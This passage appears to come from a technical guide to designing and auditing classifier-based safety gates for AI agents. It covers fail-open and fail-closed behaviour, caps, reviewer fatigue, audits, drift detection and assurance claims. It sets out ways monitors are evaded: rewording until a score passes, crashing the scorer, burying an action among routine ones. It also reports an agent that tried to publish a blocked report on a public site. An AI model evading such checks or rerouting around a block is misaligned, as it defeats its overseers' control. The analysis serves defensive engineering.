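6. *Compare the result with simply lowering the threshold.* Suppose the classifier behaves like Ray's synthetic one, with 5% misses and 20% false blocks. A lookup that catches four fifths of the missed leaks and flags 5% of harmless emails would cut misses to 1% and raise false blocks to at most 25%. Reaching 1% by lowering the classifier's threshold would block 43% of harmless mail, so here the lookup is worth adding. If it flagged a quarter of all harmless emails, the team might do just as well without it.

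## Writing the rule so that a false score does little harm

Some leaks will still get low scores, however many signals a gate combines. The damage from a false score depends on what the rule lets it do, which could be anything from releasing a single email to giving an agent wide permissions for weeks.

### Scores that restrict and scores that unlock

A gate can combine a score *s* with its fixed rules in two ways:

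restricting: allow the action if the fixed rules allow it *and* *s* < θ

unlocking: allow the action if the fixed rules allow it *or* *s* < θ

When a restricting score is falsely low, the gate still blocks everything the fixed rules forbid, but a falsely low unlocking score can cause it to release anything.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a security layer for agents that runs fixed checks before learned ones. The layer first verifies the signature on a request, confirms which policy applies and evaluates that policy. It then runs learned checks, such as a detector for personal data or a language model acting as a judge. Because the learned checks "can only add restrictions", the fixed checks still hold if a learned one fails or an attacker takes it over. Adding a policy can likewise never widen anyone's permissions. If a company policy and a department policy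 both apply, the layer allows only what both allow, forbids whatever either forbids and uses the lower of two numerical limits.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati put the fixed deny rules last, the opposite order, and still get their guarantee on named requests. The order doesn't matter as long as no stage can reverse another stage's block.

A score that can only add restrictions can't correct a fixed rule that is too strict. If the rule forbids email to anyone not on the approved list, and the new plumber isn't on it, the email stays blocked whatever the score until somebody edits the list. The fixed rules also protect only against what they forbid, so anything else the classifier misses still gets sent.

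The data rule's score restricts email compared with allowing all mail, but a low score permits more than a rule that blocks all mail to unapproved recipients. An engineer can find out how much depends on the score by setting it to 0 for every email and listing what the gate would then allow. Under the data rule, the gate would allow every email to anyone. A fixed rule that a tenant's file may go only to approved recipients would shorten the list.

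AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a design in which scores do unlock permissions. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 100, computed over its last 50 actions, which places it in one of four tiers:

| Score | Permissions |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | read and list only |
| 41–70 | write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
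| 71–90 | execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| 91–100 | full access, with checks after the fact |

Every agent starts in the lowest tier. To move up, its score must stay above the promotion threshold throughout a 50-action window. The system then removes a rule that forbade certain tools. Demotion is immediate. The score is a weighted average in which safety counts for 20%, so an agent that scored zero for safety and full marks for everything else would average 80, enough for the third tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety.

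This design lets a reliable agent do more work with fewer human approvals, but a mistake in the trust score affects many later actions. A judge that scores one kind of harmful action too high will probably do so throughout the window, and an agent under an attacker's control can behave well for 50 actions before doing damage. Even if the scoring were perfect and the actions independent, 50 actions without a violation would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of the agent's actions violate a rule. The design does check each tool call again before it runs, and some prohibitions can apply in every tier. A more cautious version would lower an agent's tier automatically when its score falls but require a person to raise it.

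### When the score is missing

A classifier can crash, time out or return a refusal instead of a number, and the gate still has to decide. A gate that blocks in this situation *fails closed*, and one that allows the action *fails open*. Suppose the score is missing for a share *u* of emails, regardless of what they contain. If the classifier's miss rate is β when it works, a gate that fails open has a miss rate of

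β + *u*(1 − β).

If β is 0.25% and scores are missing for 0.5% of emails, a gate that fails open has a miss rate of 0.75%, three times β. A gate that fails closed would instead block at most an extra 0.5% of harmless mail. An attacker who can prevent scoring, for instance with an attachment that crashes the text extractor, raises *u* to 1 for the harmful emails they send.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use gates, short programs that check an airline agent's changes to bookings against the airline's policy. The gates fail open: if one crashes, the system records the error and lets the change through, so that bugs in the gates don't create new false blocks. False blocks were a problem in their tests. When they audited the gate for baggage rules, only 2 of the 42 changes it had blocked were violations. In a set of gates for a retail shop, a bug blocked corrected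 requests that the shop's own tools would have accepted. But these gates returned wrong answers without crashing, so failing open did not help. The bookings were also simulated, and a real leak of medical data would do much more harm than a failed test.

Cedar, the policy language in AWS's design, can also fail open. Its forbid rules override its permit rules, and it denies any request that no permit rule covers. But if evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar skips that rule, even if it is a forbid rule. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but worried that an application working well with 100 rules might start denying everything because of an error in the 101st. Cedar returns the errors along with its decision, so an application can still block the request.

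The website One Cloud Please shows how this can go wrong. One rule permits connections to every endpoint, and another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field shows that the connection came from the administrators' network. When a connection comes from elsewhere, the application leaves the field out instead of setting it to "false". The forbid rule then causes an error, so Cedar skips that rule and the permit rule lets the connection through.

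An engineer can prevent a missing score from letting an email out by putting the score condition in the permit rule instead of a forbid rule. Cedar skips either rule when the score is missing. If it skips "forbid the email if its score is 0.5 or more", the email goes out under some broader permission. If it skips "permit the email if its score is below 0.5", the email stays blocked, provided no other rule permits it.

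Replacing a missing score with a neutral value hides the choice between failing open and failing closed. Ray gives malformed or refused answers a score of 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks these emails, and a gate with a threshold of 0.7 sends them, so a team that raises its threshold to reduce false blocks may also switch from failing closed to failing open without noticing. Recording "no score" as a separate value with its own rule is safer. A missing policy is also a risk because, in Rajagopalan and Rao's system, it adds no restrictions. The gate should therefore run only if every expected policy is present.

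Failing closed usually does little harm with email, because a message can wait. The gate can hold it, rerun the classifier and send it to a person after a deadline. Blocking is less clearly safe when delay does harm, as with a warning about a gas leak. For such messages, the team could set up an approved recipient in advance so no score is needed.

### Limits that ignore the score

Suppose a fraud classifier reads invoices, and a swindler has found wording that always gets a low score. The cap rule limits payments to $500 per recipient per day, so the swindler can send a hundred invoices and still collect no more than $500 that day. This limit holds whatever the classifier's miss rate, even if it is 100%.

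With 20 accounts, the swindler can collect $10,000. A *global cap* on the day's total to all recipients closes this gap. If *c* is the cap per recipient, *G* is the global cap and the attacker has *n* accounts,

daily loss ≤ min(*nc*, *G*).

With *G* at $1,500 and 20 invoices for $400 each, the gate allows the first three payments and blocks the fourth, which would bring the total to $1,600. The global cap needs only one more counter. Ray proves that a program can determine whether a violation is possible under rule sets with per-recipient caps and a fixed number of global quotas. The same question is undecidable for more general rules with counters.

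The global cap will sometimes block honest payments, such as a landlord's refunds at the end of the month, so there needs to be a procedure for raising the cap, one that the assistant can't start alone. Caps also limit only how fast money can be lost. If the landlord reads the bank statement once a week, the swindler can take $1,500 a day for seven days, or $10,500. Because the totals restart at midnight, a payment at 11:59 p.m. and another at 12:01 a.m. can together reach twice the daily cap. A total over the last 24 hours avoids that but requires the gate to store the time of each payment.

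Caps are less effective for the data rule. The gate can limit the assistant to ten emails a day to unapproved recipients, but one email can contain 500 medical records. Limits on length and attachments help, though a single sentence can still reveal a diagnosis.

The gate can also replace an irreversible step with a reversible one. It might save a suspicious email as a draft, or schedule a payment for the next day. Ray shows that such substitutions don't enlarge the class of policies that a gate can enforce, but they can reduce the harm from false blocks. If the false-block rate is α and a substitute always does at most a fraction ℓ of the harm of a block, the expected harm, measured in blocks, falls from α to at most ℓα. For example, if the gate turns 10% of harmless emails into drafts, and a draft does a fifth as much harm as a block, the harm is equivalent to blocking 2% of them. AWS's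 design records the state of a system before each action so that operators can restore it, which works for a deleted file but not for a sent email. A delay helps only if somebody might notice the problem before the delay ends.

Some actions are dangerous enough to need a person's decision whatever the score. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also suspends any user-written permission rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because commands under such a rule would skip the classifier.

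### Sending the middle scores to a person

With two thresholds, the gate can send emails with low scores, block those with high scores and refer the rest to a reviewer. This is sensible if the reviewer has time to consider each referred email properly, so the workload needs calculating first.

Take 1,000 emails a day to unapproved recipients, 50 of them leaks, and a classifier like Ray's synthetic one. Suppose the team sets the lower threshold so that only 1% of leaks score below it, and the upper threshold so that only 1% of harmless emails score above it. The approximate daily figures are:

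| Score | Decision | Harmless emails | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | send | 540 | 0.5 |
| middle | review | 400 | 21 |
| high | block | 10 | 28.5 |

The reviewer gets 421 emails a day, and 19 out of 20 are harmless. Reading them takes seven hours at a minute each. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of the leaks, 0.5 + 21*m* leaks get out each day. A single threshold with a 5% miss rate would need no reviewer, but it would let out 2.5 leaks a day and wrongly block 190 harmless emails. The review band lets out fewer leaks than this threshold only if the reviewer misses fewer than about one in ten. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

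*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* cases, then tires, losing two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 50 and the leaks are spread evenly through the day, this reviewer would catch only about a third of the leaks among the 421 emails and let around 15 a day through.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be difficult. With *C* at 50, sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones. The best policy sent 72% of the actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the gate referred 88% of routine actions, adding 50 routine actions was enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success.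 When it referred 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the results support the general pattern but not the particular numbers. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is at least consistent with that pattern.

A team should therefore choose thresholds that send a reviewer no more emails than they can read carefully. If the queue fills up, the gate should hold the extra emails instead of sending them. Otherwise, a flood of borderline messages would let emails go out unreviewed. To estimate *m*, the team can plant known leaks in the queue, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests for human oversight in general.

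People may also pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of its plans. This is only suggestive, because plans may contain more to object to.

### What an agent does after a block

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of emails, but an agent may respond to a block by trying something else. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped the second attempt. A technical fault caused the first failure, but a block by a gate could have prompted the same response.

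Ray measured such effects by running a small language model as an agent on AgentDojo's tasks, with attackers' instructions planted in the data it read. A gate scored each tool call before it ran and dropped those at or above a threshold. Ray ran the same 949 episodes without a gate and with each of two gates. One gate used a judge with 7 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.7, and the other used a judge with 3 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.5.

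| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 | .254 |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 30 | .243 |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 4 | .180 |

The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks, but only by blocking nearly four in five calls. On the 560 episodes of office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of the calls and task success fell from .264 to .163. The other gate's reduction from 45 attacks to 30 could be due to chance.

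Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes worked, and compared each episode with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the weaker gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block can send the agent down a different path, where another attack succeeds.

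Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof of this feedback, but some of them may be due to ordinary variation between runs. On these 389 episodes, 45 attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun, although nothing had changed. A team that repeats the experiment should run the ungated agent twice on every episode to see how many pairs differ by chance.

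Tests on ungated runs can't predict the effect of a gate, no matter how many runs there are. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems. In both, the assistant's first email is a leak with probability *q*, and if it isn't blocked, the second email is always harmless. If the first email is blocked, the next one is harmless in system A but is a leak with probability *p* in system B. Ungated runs contain no blocks, so the two systems produce identical records and classifier scores.

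The two systems still need different gates. Suppose the classifier gives every email the same score, so a gate that must prevent all leaks has to block every email at any step where a leak is possible. In system A, the gate blocks the first email, which stops an average of 1 − *q* harmless emails per task. In system B, it must also block the second, which raises the average to (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*). With *q* at 5% and *p* at 50%, the gate blocks 0.95 harmless emails per task in A and 1.45 in B. A team cannot determine which of the two systems it has by any analysis of the ungated records.

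Retries cause the same problem on the safety side. If the assistant attempts one leak per task in ungated runs and the classifier misses 2% of them, a team would predict that 2% of tasks leak. But if the assistant rewords the email after every block, up to ten attempts in all, and the misses are independent, 18% of tasks leak.

The effect of a gate also varies between agents. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested newer models with a gate that blocks an action when a language model predicts that it will cause harm. The gate raised the share of simulated household tasks that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's share from 28% to 21%. On digital tasks, agents with the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens on average as agents without one.

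Blocking can even help an agent finish its work. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates raised a small model's task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden change to a booking would have made the task fail. Most of the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, and the audit found all 161 of its blocks correct. That gate relied on facts in the airline's database, whereas Ray's judges had to estimate risk.

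What the agent receives after a block also makes some difference. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents on customer-service tasks succeeded 72.7% of the time without a gate, 70.9% when the gate explained each denial and 68.9% when it only refused. The first difference could be chance, but the second is unlikely to be. *ToolSafe* (2026) likewise found that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks when the run ended at the first detected attack, and more when they received feedback instead. The explanation should name the rule but leave out the score and the threshold, since an agent following planted instructions could use those numbers to reword an email until it passes.

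An explanation doesn't always help. One airline task failed in all five trials because the agent kept repeating the forbidden request. The rule therefore needs to limit retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that permits a set number of corrected attempts, then blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With a limit of three attempts, the assistant that rewords its emails would leak in about 6% of tasks instead of 18%.

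The gate should also use the scores of proposals it has already blocked. In a small model that Ray worked out exactly, all second attempts get an identical score, but a second attempt is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked first attempt scored high and only 2% of the time if it scored low. With the chance of a violation held to 5% per task, gates that applied one fixed threshold to both attempts blocked at least 1.14 harmless proposals per task on average. A gate that took the first score into account needed to block only 0.55.

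## Checking the classifier in use and stating the claim

A team can measure a gate's miss rate before installing it, but the mail may change afterwards, and the effect will be hard to see in the gate's log. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, including 50 leaks, the gate blocks 49 leaks and 95 harmless emails, 144 in all. If its miss rate rises from 2% to 20%, it blocks 135, and nine more leaks go out among the 865 emails that pass. A drop of nine blocks is within ordinary daily variation.

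A reviewer can read a blocked email and decide whether it broke the rule, but nobody can observe what the recipient would have done with it. The number of blocks therefore doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

### Auditing what the gate let through

The direct way to find misses is for people to read a random sample of the emails that passed. If a share *q* of these are leaks and the reviewers recognise every leak, the chance that *n* randomly chosen emails include at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. When one passed email in 1,000 is a leak, a 95% chance of finding one requires

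*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

That is close to the situation in the example, where a miss rate of 2% means one leak among 856 passed emails. At a minute per email, the audit takes 50 hours. If the reviewers overlook a fifth of the leaks they read, they need 3,744 emails. An audit could run as follows:

1. Log every decision with the text, the score, the threshold and the version of the classifier.
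2. Draw the sample after the emails have gone out, using random numbers that neither the assistant nor anyone who writes to it can predict.
3. Hide the scores from the reviewers, so that a low score doesn't persuade them that an email is harmless.
4. Have them label a smaller random sample of blocked emails as well.

The fourth step is necessary because the first sample gives only the share of passed emails that are leaks. If the gate passed *P* emails and blocked *B*, and the two samples put the shares of leaks at *a* and *b*, then

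miss rate ≈ *aP* / (*aP* + *bB*).

In the example, *aP* is 1 and *bB* is 49, which gives 2%.

An audit of this size can detect leaks but measures their frequency poorly. Three leaks in 3,000 emails are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 leaks per 1,000 emails.

Reviewers can find leaks faster by concentrating on risky emails. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the passed emails contains 80% of the leaks. The rate there is 8 per 1,000, so reviewing 373 of those emails gives a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. But this sample doesn't measure leaks in the other nine tenths, and reviewers would miss any email that an attacker had reworded until it scored low enough to fall there.

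A team should therefore sample both the high-risk and low-risk emails and weight the results. Suppose the gate passes 100,000 emails, and reviewers read 1,000 of the riskiest 10,000 and 1,000 of the remaining 90,000. They find eight leaks in the first group and one in the second. Each leak found in the first group represents 10 leaks, and the one in the second represents 90, so the estimate is 80 + 90 = 170 leaks, or 1.7 per 1,000 emails. Without weighting, nine leaks in 2,000 emails would give 4.5 per 1,000. The single leak from the low-risk group accounts for more than half of the weighted estimate, so its precision depends heavily on how many low-risk emails reviewers read.

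### A probe that estimates when the classifier is wrong

Choosing the risky emails requires some indication of which verdicts are wrong. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate this from a safety classifier's internal state, the several thousand numbers from which it computes its verdict. They label examples under the user's written policy, then fit two small probes. One estimates whether a "safe" verdict missed a violation, and the other whether an "unsafe" verdict blocked something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the policy labels more often than a single shared probe did. The system reverses a verdict when its estimated chance of being right is below one half.

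They tested three classifiers (Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver) on two public datasets of prompts and responses, PKU-SafeRLHF with 16,422 items and WildGuardMix with 11,708. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, applied the policy to produce the reference labels. The arrows show the change when the probes were added:

| Classifier | Dataset | Agreement with labels | Missed violations caught | False-block rate |
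|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

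The fourth column overstates the net gain because it leaves out violations that the classifier had blocked and the probe released. For the data rule, using only the reversals from pass to block is safer.

The reference labels also affect the results. Agreement with the datasets' human labels rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. On WildGuardMix, WildGuard had agreed with the human labels 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for GPT-5-Nano. Training the probes on GPT-5-Nano's labels reduced WildGuard's agreement to 95.7%. A probe of this kind moves a classifier towards the labels the probe was trained on, so it can make a good classifier worse.

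The probe shares the classifier's input and internal state. Sandoval and Topcu note that it recovers no new information about the text. The probe works because a classifier's internal state can contain relevant features that aren't reflected in its verdict. If the internal state doesn't distinguish "the tenant in 4B" from a harmless phrase, the probe can't either, and an attacker who changes the text changes the input to both. Their experiments included no adaptive attacker.

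The method also needs access to the classifier's internals, which many vendors don't provide. A probe that used only the classifier's score caught a smaller share of the missed violations, by 10 to 48 percentage points, because the classifier had confidently scored many of them as safe. An audit that picks emails scoring just below the threshold would overlook these violations for the same reason.

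### Drift and recalibration

If the probe's estimates are accurate on current traffic, their average gives the classifier's error rate without new labels. But a change in the traffic can make the estimates inaccurate, so the average is least reliable when the team most needs it. Sandoval and Topcu therefore use the estimates to raise an alarm, then have people label fresh examples.

Their alarm is a *cumulative sum* test, run separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. In its simplest form, *x*ₜ is 1 if the estimate for item *t* is below a set level and 0 otherwise, and *k* is an allowance slightly above the normal rate of such items. The running total is

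*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit. Normal traffic keeps pulling the total back to zero, while a lasting increase in doubtful verdicts makes it climb.

The researchers tried this with Llama-Guard-3 on WildGuardMix, adding one new category of harmful material at a time and raising its share of the traffic steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The classifier's slip-past rates on the ten categories ranged from 10.5% to 40.9%, with over-block rates of at most 7.0%. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. About 420 items from the new category had arrived by then, so the alarm came far too late for a gate that must stop a handful of leaks. The test also gave false alarms on 14 of 90 streams with no change. A standard test on the classifier's scores detected all 100 changes slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, with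 no false alarms, so a team without access to the internals can still watch for drift.

After an alarm, the researchers labelled 300 new items and refitted the probes, repeating this up to four times if necessary. The refitted system met their standard in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. This result is weaker than it looks because in 35 of the 79 cases the new probes caught no more violations than the old ones, and because the standard allowed a five-point drop in the share caught, which a test on 300 labels measures with a standard error of three to seven points.

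After each recalibration, the system treated the new mixture of traffic as normal. In two of five series of changes, a later category of harmful material set off no alarm, so nobody labelled anything or could tell whether the material was getting through. Random audits should therefore continue whether or not an alarm sounds.

When the mail changes, the team also has to recalibrate the conformal threshold on leaks of the new kind. A 5% limit requires at least 19 leaks, so if 5% of the new emails are leaks, people will have to read about 380 emails to find enough. Until the threshold is recalibrated, the gate can hold all mail of that kind addressed to unapproved recipients.

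### Monitoring the conditions of a proof

Control engineers have a related problem with neural networks that steer vehicles. They can prove that a vehicle stays safe if certain conditions hold, such as starting in a certain region and keeping sensor errors within limits, but the proof doesn't show whether those conditions hold when the vehicle is in use. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build a monitor for each condition to estimate the probability that it holds, then combine the estimates.

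Suppose a proof shows that the system is safe whenever a condition *A* holds. Then, whatever the monitor has observed,

Pr[safe | observations] ≥ Pr[*A* | observations].

A monitor that overstates the chance of *A* by at most *e* therefore overstates the chance of safety by at most *e*. When the proof needs two conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues multiply the two estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This assumes that the conditions fail independently. Without that assumption, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80.

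The method was tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, the product's predicted frequency of safe runs differed from the observed frequency by an average of 0.13, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product's average gap was barely smaller than the best single monitor's (0.107 against 0.111). In both cases, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 0.18 in its worst range.

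In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the conditions automatically. Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They leave the network out of the model and allow its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. A program then works backwards from the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far, and removes every sequence of estimates that could lead there. The result is the *weakest assumption*, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that guarantees safety. In the simplest version, it is an automaton with seven states, small enough to run as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the outputs break the condition.

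The monitor doesn't check whether the estimates are true. In the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. If the network keeps outputting that position and heading, the controller steers straight and the aircraft stays safe, whatever the camera shows. Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the network's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate how often the monitor would intervene. The probability of at least one intervention approached 1 as the run got longer, more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

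This method gives a discouraging result for the data rule. A false "no personal data" output causes a leak immediately, and the system has no later chance to recover. If the monitor can observe only the classifier's outputs, and those outputs may be arbitrarily wrong, the only condition that guarantees no leaks is that the classifier flags every email to an unapproved recipient. A less restrictive condition would have to depend on whether the email really contains personal data, which the gate can't observe.

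More recently, Zheng and colleagues proposed using such monitors to check the assumptions in written contracts between learned and conventional components. If an assumption fails, a simple, verified controller takes over. They acknowledge that a system can't monitor every verified property while it runs, because some depend on hidden states or future behaviour and others take too long to compute.

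An email gate can still check for the conditions under which its team measured the miss rate. It can confirm that the classifier is the tested version, that the test included the email's language and source, and that the last audit is recent enough. If any check fails, the gate falls back to holding mail to unapproved recipients.

### Writing the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. A more reliable classifier is therefore useful, but it gives no assurance until someone states the bound and gives reasons to believe it holds. They prefer to rely on guards around learned components and assume as little as possible about the components, though they accept that some guards must also use learned perception.

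For the email gate, a claim might read:

> With 95% confidence, classifier version 7 with a threshold of 0.31 will miss at most 1% of the emails containing personal data that the assistant tries to send to unapproved recipients during January 2027. The claim covers English business email of the kind sampled in November 2026, but not text altered to get a low score.

Each part needs its own evidence:

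- *Scope.* The claim covers email only, so the team needs a list of every other route by which text can leave, such as calendar invitations.
- *Operating point.* The 1% bound holds at one threshold for one version of the classifier. The evidence could be a test on 300 fresh leaks without a miss. The team should report the false-block rate at the same threshold.
- *Population.* A record of how the team drew and labelled the test emails shows which mail they represent.
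- *Attacker budget.* The example claims nothing about altered text. A stronger claim would have to state how much an attacker may change and give a proven robustness margin for changes of that size.
- *Trusted base.* This includes the gate code, the approved list, the classifier and the only route to the mail server. A proof can support the code, and a signed record can identify the classifier.
- *Expiry date.* A team that audits 100 passed emails a day needs 30 days for a 95% chance of finding a leak at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so it could renew the claim monthly. The claim should also lapse at once if the classifier, the threshold or the sources of mail change.

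*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a ledger for keeping such evidence separate. Each entry records a claim, the evidence, a verdict and the boundary within which the verdict holds. The verdict is "supported", "unsupported", "unresolved" or "not evaluated". "Unresolved" means that the evidence fits more than one explanation, so this verdict does not justify relying on the claim.

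Alzahrani applied the ledger to an agent that allocates investments in a simulated market. The agent contains no language model, but it has a gate that accepts or rejects the market forecasts it uses. In the ledger, the claim that the agent's actions met their constraints is supported for the recorded runs. The claim that the gate certifies good decisions is unsupported, because the gate compares a single loss with a forecast of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which can't establish whether that forecast is right.

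Alzahrani then bypassed the gate. In five simulated runs, every action still met the constraints, the records of how the agent had calculated its actions stayed intact, and the portfolio's largest fall in value was 9.9%, less than under any other attack tested. Five runs are too few to compare the attacks, but they show that outcomes can be good and records complete even when the check isn't running. An email team could test whether its gate is running by regularly sending a fictitious medical record to an unapproved address of its own and confirming that the gate blocks it.

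A ledger for the email gate might contain these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code blocks every email to an unapproved recipient that scores θ or more | computer-checked proof | supported | this version of the code |
| The classifier misses at most 1% of leaks in ordinary mail | no misses in 300 leaks | supported with 95% confidence | mail like the sample, until 31 January |
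| The miss rate stays below 1% when somebody rewords the leaks | 50 attempts, none successful | unresolved | only the wordings tried |
| The classifier works on chat messages | none | not evaluated | none |
| No personal data leaves by email | an audit found one leak | unsupported | none |

### Legal and standards requirements

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to make part of this claim. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the requirement. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, so an ordinary email assistant would often fall outside the requirement.

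Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must deal with the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, as could happen with a classifier that learns from its users' complaints about blocked mail. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

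The article sets no maximum miss rate and no attacker budget. A provider could declare a single accuracy figure without separating misses from false blocks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk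 systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development.

Carmakers have a more specific document for learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, control the data used to train and test it, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the component after release. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses before a full international standard exists. An email team could borrow its structure, but it applies only to road vehicles.
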